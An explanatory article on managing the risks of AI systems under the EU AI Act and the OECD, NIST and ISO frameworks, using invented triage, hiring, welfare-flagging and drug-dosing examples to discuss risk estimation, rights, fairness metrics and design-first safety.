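# Managing the risks of AI systems in development and in deployment

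## What AI risk management is and who does it at each stage

AI risk management is the organised work of finding out how an artificial intelligence (AI) system could harm people, judging how likely and serious each harm is, reducing the danger, and checking afterwards that the reduction holds. Harm includes injury and violations of legal rights, as when a hiring tool marks applicants down because of their sex. Makers of aircraft, drugs and machines have worked this way for decades. AI systems are harder to assess because developers train most current ones on data instead of writing out each rule, so reading the code does not show how a system will treat an unusual case. Organisations also use the same system in places its developers have never seen. A company can therefore do only part of the work while it builds the system, and the rest has to wait until a particular hospital, bank or employer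 starts using it.

The example here is a fictional tool for hospital triage, which means deciding which patients to treat first. A company sells the software to emergency departments. A nurse enters a new patient's age, complaint, pulse, blood pressure and oxygen level, and the software returns an urgency level from 1 (most urgent) to 5 and reorders the waiting list. The nurse can override it. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, sets detailed requirements for certain classes of "high-risk" system, such as those for hiring, credit or medical devices. The draft examples in the European Commission's *Essential Services* classify AI that prioritises emergency-department patients as high-risk.

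### The lifecycle and the two main roles

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an agreement among mostly wealthy democracies that their ministers revised in 2024, divides the life of an AI system into seven phases. For the triage tool they would look roughly like this:

| Phase | What happens with the triage tool | Who mostly does it |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and design | Deciding that the tool will rank adult patients and that a nurse can override it | Company |
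| Collect and process data | Assembling old emergency records and correcting errors in them | Company, with records from partner hospitals |
| Build or adapt models | Training the model that computes the urgency level | Company |
| Test, evaluate, verify and validate | Comparing its rankings with those of experienced clinicians | Company, sometimes inside a partner hospital |
| Make available or deploy | Installing the software and training the nurses | Both |
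| Operate and monitor | Using it daily and looking for patients it ranked too low | Hospital, reporting to the company |
| Retire | Switching it off and returning to another method | Either |

The phases often repeat and need not run in this order. For example, a company that retrains its model on records from last winter's patients is collecting data while its customers operate the tool.

The AI Act assigns most of its duties according to whether an organisation is a provider or a deployer. Under the definitions in the European Commission's edition of *Article 3*, a provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. A hospital that writes its own triage software is both. If a hospital buys a tool for ordering the waiting room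 and starts using it to decide who gets an intensive-care bed, it has changed the tool's purpose. It may then take on the provider's obligations, according to *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

The OECD text counts patients, who hold neither role, as "stakeholders", a term for everyone involved in or affected by a system. It reserves the term "AI actors" for those who play an active part.

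### Hazard, harm, risk and purpose

A hazard is a possible source of harm. In the triage tool, it could be a model that gives low urgency to heart attacks without chest pain. Harm is what happens to someone as a result, such as lasting heart damage after two hours in the waiting room. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all the measures have been taken. The Act's rules also rely on the terms "hazard", "harm" and "residual risk", but the Act doesn't define them, so the meanings given here are the ordinary ones from product safety.

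The range of risks a provider has to consider depends on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider designed it for, including the specific context and conditions. The instructions, technical documentation and sales materials all define that purpose. If a company promises faster triage "for every patient" in its brochure, it will have a hard time arguing later that it never meant the tool for children.

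Providers must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. For example, it is easy to foresee that a nurse with forty people waiting at three in the morning might stop looking at the patients and just follow the list.

### The loop, step by step

*Article 9* of the Act, in the European Commission's edition, requires the provider to run a risk management process continuously through the whole lifecycle and review it regularly. Under the four steps in Article 9(2), the provider identifies and analyses the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights; estimates and evaluates the risks of intended use and foreseeable misuse; evaluates any further risks that appear in data from after release; and adopts measures to manage them. Article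 9 separately requires testing, so the full cycle is identify, estimate, evaluate, treat, test, monitor and repeat.

Identifying risks usually takes knowledge from more than one group of people. The company knows, for instance, that very few of its training records came from patients over ninety. The nurses know that the oxygen sensor misreads cold fingers and that relatives often translate for patients who do not speak the local language. The company draws up the list of risks, so the list will include what the nurses know only if somebody asks them.

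To estimate a risk is to put a size on it, in numbers where possible. For patients whom the tool wrongly ranks low, a crude estimate of serious harms per year is

$$H = N \times c \times m \times d$$

where $N$ is the number of patients, $c$ the share whose condition is time-critical, $m$ the share of those whom the tool ranks too low, and $d$ the share of the wrongly ranked who suffer serious damage from the delay. Take invented figures: 40,000 patients a year, 2% of them time-critical, 5% of those ranked too low, and 10% of those seriously damaged because the wait is two hours. That makes 800 critical patients, 40 wrong rankings and 4 people seriously harmed. Now move the same software, with the same error rate, to a hospital where everyone sees a doctor within twenty minutes, and suppose $d$ falls to 1%. The expected harm drops to 0.4 people a year. The company can measure $m$. It can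 only guess at $c$ and $d$, which depend on the hospital's patients and staffing.

Evaluating means deciding whether a risk of that size is acceptable. Article 9(5) requires the residual risk to be acceptable for each hazard and for the system overall, but it does not set a numerical threshold or say who decides what is acceptable. In practice the provider decides, because it runs the process. A sensible evaluator would compare the tool with nurses working without it, who also miss heart attacks. The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to adversely affect people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. The hospital can make its own judgement when it decides whether to buy the tool, but patients usually have no say.

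The next step is to treat the risk. Article 9 puts design changes ahead of added controls, and both ahead of instructions and training. The company might build in a fixed rule that patients with very low oxygen always go to level 1. If that cuts $m$ from 5% to 2%, the expected harm at the slow hospital falls from 4 people a year to 1.6, which is the residual risk. The hospital could have a nurse recheck everyone who has waited thirty minutes, which lowers $d$ without changing the software. The company can recommend this check in its instructions but cannot make a hospital pay for the nurse.

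Article 9(3) draws the legal boundary at about this point. The article covers only those risks that someone can reasonably reduce or eliminate through the development or design of the system, or through adequate technical information. Harm that comes purely from an understaffed ward therefore falls outside the provider's process, however real it is for the patient. (The drafting is looser elsewhere. Article 9(2) ties the measures to risks found under intended use, which read literally would leave out misuse. Article 9(5) refers to all the risks from the earlier steps, so the wider reading seems the better one.)

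Testing checks whether the measures work and helps the provider choose among them. The provider may test at any point in development and must test before release, using metrics and probabilistic thresholds it has defined beforehand. For the triage tool, a threshold might be that no more than 2% of time-critical patients are placed below level 2. Setting that figure in advance prevents the company from seeing a result of 4% and then deciding that 4% is acceptable. The Act also permits testing in real-world conditions, for which the company needs a hospital that agrees to take part. When the company tests without a hospital, it holds the results, and the hospital knows only what the company chooses or is required to disclose.

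After release, the hospital becomes better informed than the company about how the tool performs. The hospital learns which patients deteriorated in the waiting room, while the company may see only the urgency levels the tool assigned. The hospital can stop using the tool immediately, but it relies on the company to repair the model, and the company may not know that anything is wrong. Post-market monitoring, the provider's planned collection and review of experience from use, is meant to get the hospital's knowledge back to the company.

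Some of the missing knowledge is also sensitive. Checking whether the tool ranks one ethnic group too low requires data on ethnicity, which privacy law restricts. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the Act, acknowledges in its preamble that deployers' actions can cause bias too. It allows deployers of high-risk systems to process such data in exceptional cases, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but does not require them to look for bias.

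The cycle starts again when the company releases a new version, the hospital opens a children's ward, or monitoring reveals a hazard nobody had listed. The OECD's *Advancing accountability in AI* ties each actor's accountability to its role, context and ability to act. That principle is reasonable, but in the triage case the organisation able to act is repeatedly not the one that knows what to do, so managing the risks depends a good deal on what the two tell each other.

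### What NIST and ISO 31000 add

Two general frameworks cover parts of the process that Article 9 treats only briefly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published version 1.0 of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It groups the work into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. Its lifecycle stages are adapted from the OECD's, according to a machine-readable rendering, lmodel's *AiLifecycleStageEnum*. The useful addition is "govern", which covers who inside an organisation answers for a risk and who can stop a release. NIST wrote the framework for everyone involved with a system, so a hospital can use it as readily as a software company. ISO 31000, a guideline from the International Organization for Standardization whose 2018 edition applies to any risk in any organisation, adds a step before identification, in which the organisation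 sets the scope, the context and the criteria for judging risks. It also calls for consultation throughout, which would include the triage nurses. However, it defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, meaning the organisation's own objectives. By that definition, a hospital could manage its exposure to lawsuits very well and still leave patients waiting too long.

### When the EU requirements apply

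Article 9 does not yet bind anyone. The European Union's amending Regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk requirements, which were due to start applying in August 2026. Its preamble blames late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Together with the dates that stayed in place, which the law firm Cooley lists, the calendar now runs as follows:

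| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual images of identifiable people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
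| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements for stand-alone systems in listed uses, such as hiring, credit and emergency triage |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements for systems embedded in, or themselves forming, regulated products such as medical devices |

A triage tool can fall on both of the last two lines. If it also gives clinical guidance on individual patients, it probably counts as a medical device, and Osborne Clarke reads the Commission's draft guidelines as applying both sets of obligations in parallel. The product route covers devices that need sign-off from an independent assessor. The lawyer Nils Lölfing, quoted in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026), says these are roughly Class IIa and above in the EU's ranking of devices by risk. On a plain reading, a triage tool on both lines would meet the 2027 date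 first. Its maker does not need two separate risk processes, because Article 9(10) lets a provider include the Act's steps in a process that other EU law already requires.

The rules are lighter for systems already on the market. If the company sells its first copy in November 2027, the high-risk requirements apply to that tool only if its design changes significantly, and the company can keep selling identical copies without such a change. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. (Cooley describe 2030 as an extended deadline for public-sector systems in general, but the date appears in the paragraph on systems already in circulation.) Some hospitals may therefore run tools for years that never went through the Article 9 risk management process, and any protection for their patients will have to come from other law and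 the hospitals' own checks.

### Before release or in use

Researchers at MIT used a language model to sort the documents in AGORA, a collection of AI governance texts, by lifecycle stage. They found that the texts mention risks most often at deployment and operation, and not at data collection. Counting mentions doesn't measure how strict a duty is, however, and Article 9 requires the provider to do most of the work before the first sale. The triage arithmetic gives some support both to managing risk before release and to managing it during use. The company can measure and lower the tool's error rate before release, at least for patients who resemble those in its test data. But the number of critical patients and the length of their wait vary by hospital and season, so the risks that depend on them may only be measurable in use.

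## Risks to safety and risks to fundamental rights

The AI Act requires providers to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights by the same steps, although safety and rights come from different legal traditions. A safety assessor estimates how much harm a system will do and tries to reduce it, whereas a court deciding a rights case examines whether somebody had a good enough reason to treat a person in a certain way, and the amount of harm may hardly matter. Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, warn that a law combining the two traditions can fail if it ignores their structural differences.

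### Safety risk as a sum

The simplest way to combine probability and severity, as the Act's definition of risk requires, is to multiply them. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, write the result as expected risk:

$$R = \sum_{E} P(E) \times s(E)$$

Here $E$ ranges over all possible harmful events, $P(E)$ is the probability of each, and $s(E)$ is its severity. The triage estimate of 4 people seriously harmed a year is a sum of this kind with only one type of event. A fuller version would add milder events, such as an extra hour in pain, with smaller values of $s(E)$.

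The formula is less objective than it looks, because the assessor has to choose what counts as an event. Suppose a triage tool seriously harms 1 patient in 100,000. The risk to any one patient is negligible, but a hospital with 40,000 patients a year has about a 33% chance of at least one such harm in that time. Both figures are correct, and a provider that wants a low number will quote the figure for a single patient.

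Gasiola and colleagues point out that a company could similarly lower its calculated risk by collecting less data, because estimating probability purely from observed frequency gives zero for a harm that has not happened yet. They call such tactics "risk hacking". A cautious assessor would instead use an upper limit on the probability. After 300 uses without a serious harm, the usual 95% upper limit is still about 1%, which at the same hospital would mean up to about 400 people seriously harmed a year.

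Expected risk also treats a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people as equal to the certainty of killing one person, though few people would regulate the two alike. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act puts severity before probability. It bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places, with some exceptions, regardless of how likely harm is. Probability matters later, for instance when a provider argues that its system poses no significant risk even though it falls in a listed area such as hiring.

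### Rights as a series of questions

A court that reviews a limit on a fundamental right works through a proportionality test. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights contains the general version in Article 52. Take a fictional hiring tool that marks applicants down for gaps in their employment history:

1. **Interference.** Does the tool restrict a right at all? If women have more gaps than men because of childcare, the rule puts women at a disadvantage, so it touches their right to equal treatment.
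2. **Legitimate aim.** Does the employer want something the law allows it to want? Finding people who will do the job well qualifies.
3. **Suitability.** Does the rule serve that aim? If gaps turn out not to predict performance, the employer has lost.
4. **Necessity.** Would something less harmful work as well? A short work test might.
5. **Proportionality in the narrow sense.** If nothing milder works, is the gain important enough to justify the burden on the women it affects?

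A rule that fails any step is not justified. If the work test is as good as the gap rule, the money the gap rule saves cannot justify using it. The Charter also requires any limit on a right to have a basis in law, and it protects the "essence" of each right, which no benefit can outweigh. The Charter mainly binds public authorities, but discrimination law applies a shorter version of the test to private employers. Under that version, a neutral-looking rule that disadvantages one sex must have a legitimate aim and use appropriate and necessary means. An employer whose tool used sex itself in its scoring would rarely be able to justify it, because EU law allows direct discrimination only under narrow exceptions.

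### Why a low average harm does not settle the rights question

The triage tool is useful here too, again with invented figures. Suppose that 4 of 40,000 patients a year come to serious harm because nurses working alone miss their cases, and that the tool cuts this to 1.6. One patient in ten needs an interpreter, and the tool relies heavily on how patients describe their complaint.

| | Patients | Harmed per year, nurses alone | Harmed per year, with tool | Individual risk with tool |
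|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interpreter needed | 36,000 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 1 in 60,000 |
| Interpreter needed | 4,000 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1 in 4,000 |
| All | 40,000 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 1 in 25,000 |

Before the tool, every patient faced a 1 in 10,000 risk of serious harm. The total number of serious harms has since fallen by 60%, and a provider that had set its limit at 2 a year would approve the tool. But patients who need an interpreter are now two and a half times as likely to be harmed as before, and fifteen times as likely as everyone else. Language is one of the grounds on which the Charter forbids discrimination. The tool probably fails at the necessity step, because the hospital could let nurses alone rank the patients who need an interpreter. This would also reduce the total to 1.0 serious harms a year, but a provider already under its limit would have had no reason to look for this change. If no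 such remedy existed, the last step of the proportionality test would be hard. Withdrawing the tool would prevent 0.6 serious harms a year among patients who need an interpreter but lead to 3 more among the others, and the test has no formula for weighing these against each other.

A person's right can also be violated without any harm that would count in the sum. In *Bindl v Commission*, which Gasiola and colleagues cite, an EU court awarded €400 to someone whose personal data the Commission had unlawfully transferred outside the EU. The loss was very small, but the transfer was still unlawful. Malgieri and Santos (2025), in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, report the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt's view that the EU's Court of Justice looks for the violation of a norm and does not require proof of harm.

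### Can a risk to a right be "acceptable"?

Article 9(5) of the Act requires residual risk to be acceptable, and this applies to risks to rights as well as risks of injury. A 2025 post on the Oxford Law Blogs describes this as the language of product safety, "not a bill of rights". An engineer can reasonably call one brake failure per billion kilometres acceptable, but it is much less clear what the equivalent statement about discrimination would be.

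Organisations still have a practical reason to use a risk process for rights, because they have to look for problems before they occur and risk management is the method they already have. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions, takes this approach in its *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025), which builds on ISO 31000. Because ISO 31000 measures risk against an organisation's own objectives, the EDPS assumes that the institution's objective is to process personal data without impeding people's rights. The source of risk is the processing, the "event" is a breach of a data protection rule, and the consequence is any resulting material or non-material harm to the person.

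The EDPS guidance lists risks and technical measures for them, but each institution must estimate likelihood and impact and decide what risk it will tolerate. An institution that cannot reduce a risk by reasonable means has to find another solution and consult the EDPS. The EDPS issued the guidance as a data protection authority and not under the AI Act, so the guidance shows how a regulator combines rights with risk management but does not interpret Article 9.

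The guidance describes risk as likelihood times impact, but the grid it reproduces does not follow that formula. It rates every event with a very significant impact as "very high" risk, however unlikely the event is. If the four levels on each side are numbered from 1 to 4, an unlikely event with a very significant impact scores 1 × 4, and a very likely event with a very limited impact scores 4 × 1. The products are equal, yet the grid rates the first event "very high" and the second "medium". A severe interference therefore does not become acceptable by being rare, at least until someone takes measures. This is close to the severity-first reading of the AI Act.

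Legal scholars object that fundamental rights do not belong in a risk grid. *Demystifying the modernized European data protection regime* (Yeung and Bygrave, 2021) is a main source of this argument, which Malgieri and Santos take up. On this view, a fundamental right is a moral boundary that protects human dignity, and it is a mistake to treat it as an asset with a possible loss attached. The practical worry is that assessors will count what they can measure, mostly money and medical injury, and overlook interferences with privacy or free expression that cause no financial loss. They are even more likely to overlook collective rights.

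In *Managing the safety, health and fundamental right risks of AI systems*, a post on a forum for people who write standards, Prinzie illustrates the objection with a student whom an AI system wrongly rejects from an education programme. Benefits elsewhere, Prinzie writes, typically cannot compensate for infringing that student's right. Prinzie then asks whether anyone knows a method for setting an acceptable level of risk. The one reply recommended an interdisciplinary approach and pointed to a draft about network management. A forum thread is weak evidence, but the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights found the same gap when it interviewed providers, deployers and experts. According to its report *Assessing high-risk AI* (2025), many of those who develop, sell and use AI in high-risk areas do not know how to assess or reduce risks to rights systematically.

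Malgieri and Santos agree with much of the objection, but I think they also give the best reply to it, one that moves the debate forward.

Malgieri and Santos distinguish violations of rights, which a court either finds or does not, from interferences with rights, which come in degrees. Staring at someone in a crowd interferes slightly with that person's private life, filming them there interferes more, and filming them through their living-room window interferes more still. EU judges already grade interferences by severity. In *Tele2 Sverige*, a case about laws that made telecoms companies store everyone's traffic and location data, the Court of Justice held that the interference was so serious that only the fight against serious crime could justify it. Severity therefore has a place in rights law, although Malgieri and Santos would assess it on several scales, including how the people affected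 see it, rather than by damage alone.

Gasiola and colleagues add that severity can be assessed without a common unit of measurement. The Commission concluded in its impact assessment for the Act that nobody could put a monetary value on effects on fundamental rights. An assessor can still rank interferences as milder or graver, as courts do when they let one right prevail over another. MediaLaws' *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights* describes a tool that goes further, multiplying severity by probability to produce a score for each Charter right. Separate scores prevent a provider from offsetting a loss in one right with a gain in another unnoticed, but the scores are only rankings, so an 8 does not mean twice the interference of a 4.

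Much of the disagreement seems to come from two uses of the word "acceptable". A university that uses an admissions tool knows it will wrongly reject some applicants, as human admissions officers do. If the university has reduced these errors as far as it reasonably can and offers an appeal, it can hardly avoid accepting the rest, because any selective process will make some. Now suppose the tool rejects deaf applicants because its interview software cannot process their speech, and the university leaves it alone because few deaf people apply. The university would be tolerating a known and unjustified interference with their rights because it is rare. A score that multiplies probability by severity can rate both situations the same. Article 9(5) makes sense for the unavoidable errors, but it should not excuse the treatment of the deaf applicants, and a provider's finding that the risk was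 acceptable would not stop them from suing under discrimination law.

An economic reading of "acceptable" has the same problem. Under this reading, the provider would add measures as long as each one costs less than the harm it prevents. In the triage example, fixing the tool for patients who need an interpreter prevents 0.6 serious harms a year. If these patients made up nine-tenths of the total, the same fix would prevent nine times as many harms and justify nine times the budget. So the smaller a minority is, the weaker its claim to protection, which is roughly what equality law exists to prevent.

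The Commission's original proposal was stricter, requiring providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". In *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) called this criterion unworkable, especially if read narrowly, and argued for a reasonableness standard. The final text limits the duty to what is "technically feasible" through design and development.

Smuha and Yeung (2025), in *The European Union's AI Act*, doubt that providers should judge which risks are acceptable, because their view may differ sharply from that of the people who bear the risks. The replies about measurement do not resolve this, because the provider would still be the one applying a better severity scale. Smuha and Yeung also see a gap in Article 9(3), which limits the risk management process to risks that design or information can reduce. A provider could take this to mean that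 it may ignore a rights risk it cannot fix. They point to another reading that fits the Act's purpose better, under which a provider may not sell a system if the risks it cannot fix are unacceptable.

Technical standards will not fill the gap soon. The draft European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptability but specifies no acceptable levels. It covers criteria for interferences with rights in an informative annex, which contains no binding requirements. The text may still change, as the German standards body's public enquiry on it ran until 11 November 2026 (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026).

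### Measuring unequal treatment

Equal treatment seems the easiest right to quantify, since an assessor can compare groups. The EDPS expects institutions to identify, measure and reduce bias, and to prevent or correct any discriminatory outcome. To do that, they must decide what should be equal across groups.

In a hypothetical example, a city uses a system to flag welfare claims for investigation, as Amsterdam once planned to. The system catches 80% of claims with serious errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct claims in each of two groups of claimants, so it treats the groups identically by those two measures.

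| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True cases | 100 (10%) | 200 (20%) |
| True cases flagged | 80 | 160 |
| Correct claims wrongly flagged | 90 | 80 |
| All flags | 170 | 240 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 47% | 67% |

Investigators will find nothing wrong in more than half of the flagged files from Group A, compared with one in three from Group B. The system's error rate is 10% for both groups, but Group A has more correct claims that can be wrongly flagged and fewer true cases to find.

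The general relation is short. Let $b$ be the base rate, meaning the share of true cases in a group, $t$ the share of true cases the system catches, and $f$ the share of the others it wrongly flags. Then

$$\frac{\text{correct flags}}{\text{wrong flags}} = \frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{t}{f}$$

In both groups $t/f$ is 0.8 / 0.1, or 8. The base-rate factor is 1/9 in Group A and 1/4 in Group B, which gives 80 correct flags to 90 wrong ones in Group A and 160 to 80 in Group B. If $t$ and $f$ are the same in both groups and $b$ differs, the ratios of correct to wrong flags must differ unless $f$ or $t$ is zero. If $f$ is zero, the system never flags a correct claim, so all flags are right in both groups. If $t$ is zero, it never catches a true case, so all flags are wrong in both groups. In real systems neither rate is zero, and engineering cannot remove the conflict.

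The city can equalise the share of correct flags if it gives up equal error rates. It could demand stronger evidence before flagging anyone in Group A. If the system then catches 60 true cases and wrongly flags 30 people in that group, 67% of its flags are correct, as in Group B, but it misses 40 true cases instead of 20. Or the city could loosen the standard for Group B until the system wrongly flags 180 people while still catching 160 true cases. Then 47% of flags are correct in both groups, but the city investigates 100 more innocent people. A third measure is the share of each group that gets flagged. The original system flags 17% of Group A and 24% of Group B, and equalising those shares would shift the errors again.

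Each measure protects different people. Equal wrongly-flagged rates give claimants who have done nothing wrong the same chance of being left alone, whatever group they belong to. Someone already flagged has more reason to care how often flags are right, particularly if investigators treat a flag as near-proof. If the flag brought extra help instead of an investigation, the worst error would be a missed case. A statistician can tell the city what errors each choice would produce, but not whose protection matters more. That depends on how a flag affects people and what the city owes them, which is the kind of judgement the last step of the proportionality test calls for.

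A company must set its metrics before testing, but this duty does not specify which fairness measure to use, so a software firm may end up deciding a question that a city council ought to debate.

The base rates may also be unreliable. A city usually estimates them from past investigations, and if its inspectors checked Group B twice as often as Group A, the records would show twice as many cases in Group B even if both groups made errors equally often. Developers can partly correct for this by reweighting the training data, which means giving some records more influence than others. But they first need to know how the inspectors chose whom to check, and the old files may not record that.

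## Building safety into the design, and the case for acting early

Engineers who build machines have long ranked the ways of reducing risk. They first try to remove the hazard through the design, then put guards around whatever hazard is left, and only then warn users about it. Article 9(5) of the AI Act follows the same order for providers of AI systems.

### From machine guards to the AI Act

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2003), a standard for designers, calls design measures "the first and most important step" in reducing risk because protective features built into the machine will probably keep working, whereas guards can fail, people can defeat them, and users may not follow instructions. For example, a press that closes too gently to crush a finger needs no cage. If the job requires more force, the maker adds a cage with a switch that stops the press when somebody opens the cage, and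 then, as the last measure, a sticker telling people to keep their hands clear.

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually cited as Guide 51, is a guide for committees that write safety standards. It repeats this reasoning almost word for word and applies it to products of every kind. Guide 51 does not allow instructions to replace a design change or guard that could have reduced the risk. Committees must also take care that a measure against one risk does not create another that is intolerable. Both documents base the claim that guards and instructions fail on "experience", and neither gives a failure rate.

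The current edition of the machinery standard, ISO 12100, dates from 2010. A draft revision (ISO, 2025) added the "unintended self-evolving behaviour" of AI to the list of reasons a machine might malfunction. The revision has been slow. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, reports a negative vote at ISO at the end of 2025, and a third draft came out in July 2026.

Article 9(5) of the AI Act requires three kinds of measures from providers. Under (a), the provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design and development. Under (b), it must add controls "where appropriate" for risks it cannot eliminate. Under (c), it must give deployers information and, again where appropriate, training. The European Commission's edition of the article also requires the provider to consider what knowledge and experience it can expect from the deployer. A company that sells to a teaching hospital with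 many specialists can therefore leave more to its users than one that sells to care homes.

### The ranking applied to a drug-dosing assistant

Imagine a company that makes software to suggest methotrexate doses for a rheumatology clinic. Patients with rheumatoid arthritis take this drug once a week, and taking the weekly dose every day can kill them. The company's model learned from records in which most drugs are taken daily, so the company worries that the model will sometimes suggest a daily dose.

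The design measure is an order form that accepts only a weekly dose of up to 25 milligrams, so the model can fill in the number but cannot order a daily dose. The control is software that holds every order until a pharmacist approves it. The information measure is a printed warning for the prescriber to check how often the patient takes the drug.

In software, design and control are easy to confuse. Suppose the model writes free text and a second program rejects any order containing the word "daily". That program is a guard, and it fails when the model writes "one tablet each morning". Under ISO's draft, a measure is inherently safe design only if it works without guards or protective devices. By that definition, the filters that AI companies put around their models are guards, even when the companies call them safety by design.

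Some invented numbers show why the ranking matters. Without any measures, the model would produce 100 dangerous orders a year. The form prevents 90 of them. The other 10 are doses within the limit that are wrong for a particular patient, for example one whose kidneys clear the drug too slowly. The pharmacists catch 80% of those, and the warning stops a quarter of what the pharmacists miss:

$$100 \times (1-0.9) \times (1-0.8) \times (1-0.25) = 1.5$$

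The product is the same in any order, so this arithmetic can't justify the ranking. The ranking depends on how well each factor holds up when conditions are bad. Suppose half the pharmacists are on holiday and those who remain catch only 50% of dangerous orders. The rate of dangerous orders getting past them would rise from 20 to 50 a year without the form, and from 2 to 5 with it.

The formula also underestimates the risk, because it assumes that the layers fail independently. A pharmacist who has come to expect sensible doses from the software may check less carefully, and the 10 errors the form lets through are the subtle ones, which are harder to catch.

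The form's dose limit protects patients only as long as the hospital uses the software for its intended purpose. Some cancer treatments use far higher doses of methotrexate, so if the cancer ward borrows the software, its doctors will have to work around the form or give too little of the drug.

### Engineering strategies for machine learning

Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, worked out what such measures could look like for systems that learn from data. They define safety as reducing two things, the risk of serious harm and the "epistemic uncertainty" about it, which means not knowing the probabilities in the first place. Standard training deals only with the first, and only on average. It looks for the model $h$ with the lowest mean error over $m$ training examples:

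$$\text{mean error of } h = \frac{L(h(x_1), y_1) + L(h(x_2), y_2) + \dots + L(h(x_m), y_m)}{m}$$

Here each $x$ is a case, each $y$ is the right answer for it, and $L$ is the penalty for the difference between that answer and the model's. A kind of patient missing from the examples adds nothing to this sum, so the model's output for such patients depends on assumptions built into the training method rather than on evidence.

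Varshney and Alemzadeh looked for machine learning counterparts to four strategies that engineers use in many fields. The last column below applies them to the dosing assistant.

| Strategy | In engineering | In machine learning | In the dosing assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | An airship without hydrogen | Models that people can read; leaving out inputs that do not cause the outcome | A form that only expresses weekly doses |
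| Safety reserves | A beam that can carry more than its planned load | Training for the worst plausible conditions; limiting the gap in harm between groups | Suggested doses well below the toxic level |
| Safe fail | Fuses, dead man's switches on trains | A "reject option", where the model declines and a person decides | Unusual patients go straight to a pharmacist |
| Procedural safeguards | Audits, training, posted warnings | Interfaces that guide users; open data that outsiders can audit | The printed warning |

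They had tried the first strategy at IBM, on a model that predicted which employees would resign within six months. Because the model consisted of readable rules, the team noticed that it relied on contracts obliging some staff to stay for a fixed period after IBM bought their company. This pattern fitted the old data but would not have held in future. The team might have missed it in a model that nobody could read.

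A second project concerned loans for solar panels in rural India. Including applicants' surnames made the model a couple of percentage points more accurate but its results less fair, because surnames there strongly indicate religion and caste. Removing the surnames was not enough, because other inputs can carry the same information. Varshney and Alemzadeh therefore suggest a reserve that limits the expected harm to a protected group to 5/4 of the harm to everyone else. The triage tool that exposed patients who needed an interpreter to fifteen times the risk of other patients would far exceed that limit.

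In safe fail, developers usually trigger the reject option when a case lies close to the boundary between two answers. This works when the training data contains many similar cases, but for a very unusual patient, the model can be wrong even when the case is far from the boundary. It is safer to send every case with a rare combination of features to a person, as the IBM team did for an Australian employee who had gone 17 years without a promotion and resembled nobody else in the data.

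The paper sets a strict standard for inherently safe design. Explaining a complex model after training does not meet it, because the explanation is not the rule the model uses. Large neural networks, which run most current AI products, would not meet the standard. Their developers can still restrict the system around the network, including what it can output and which tools it can operate, as the order form does. The paper offers a framework with examples, but it does not measure how much harm any of the four strategies prevents.

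### Three premises for acting early

The case for doing this work early rests on three premises:

1. A change costs less early in development than late.
2. Design measures keep working whatever users do.
3. Early action prevents harm, whereas a provider that waits discovers the harm through the people who suffer it.

If all three hold, a provider should reduce as much risk as it can before release.

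The evidence for the first premise is weaker than its reputation suggests. It comes mainly from Barry Boehm, an American software engineer, whose book *Software Engineering Economics* (1981) drew on large projects at IBM, Bell Labs and two other companies. In one chart, fixing a mistaken requirement takes about 40 times as much effort at acceptance testing, when users try out the finished software, as at the start. Another chart shows the effort rising a hundredfold before delivery for large projects, and less steeply for small ones.

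Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced later citations and found that nearly all of them led back to Boehm's book or related work. One widely used table listed nine "studies" of the effect. Only Boehm's used data from real projects, and four of the others were made-up examples.

They then tested the claim on 171 commercial software projects from 2006 to 2014, whose developers had logged their working time in minutes. For each fault, the logs recorded the phase in which it arose and the phase in which somebody removed it. These are the median times to fix one fault:

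| Fault arose in | Fixed at the first check | Fixed in integration testing | Fixed in system testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 min | 33 min | 24 min |
| Design | 11 min | 17 min | 13 min |
| Coding | 10 min | 14 min | 13 min |

Faults from the planning phase had the largest increase in time to fix, from 8 minutes at the requirements review to 24 minutes in unit testing, when developers test single components. This was the only statistically significant increase, and none of the increases came near a factor of 40.

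Fix times varied so much that even the rise from 13 to 33 minutes was not statistically significant, so the study is better evidence against a hundredfold rise than against any rise. The projects were also small, with a median of six people and 61 days. All used the Team Software Process, which trains developers to catch faults early and comes from the institute where two of the paper's authors worked. Developers removed 44% of the faults before coding. Early checking may therefore be part of the reason fix times rose so little.

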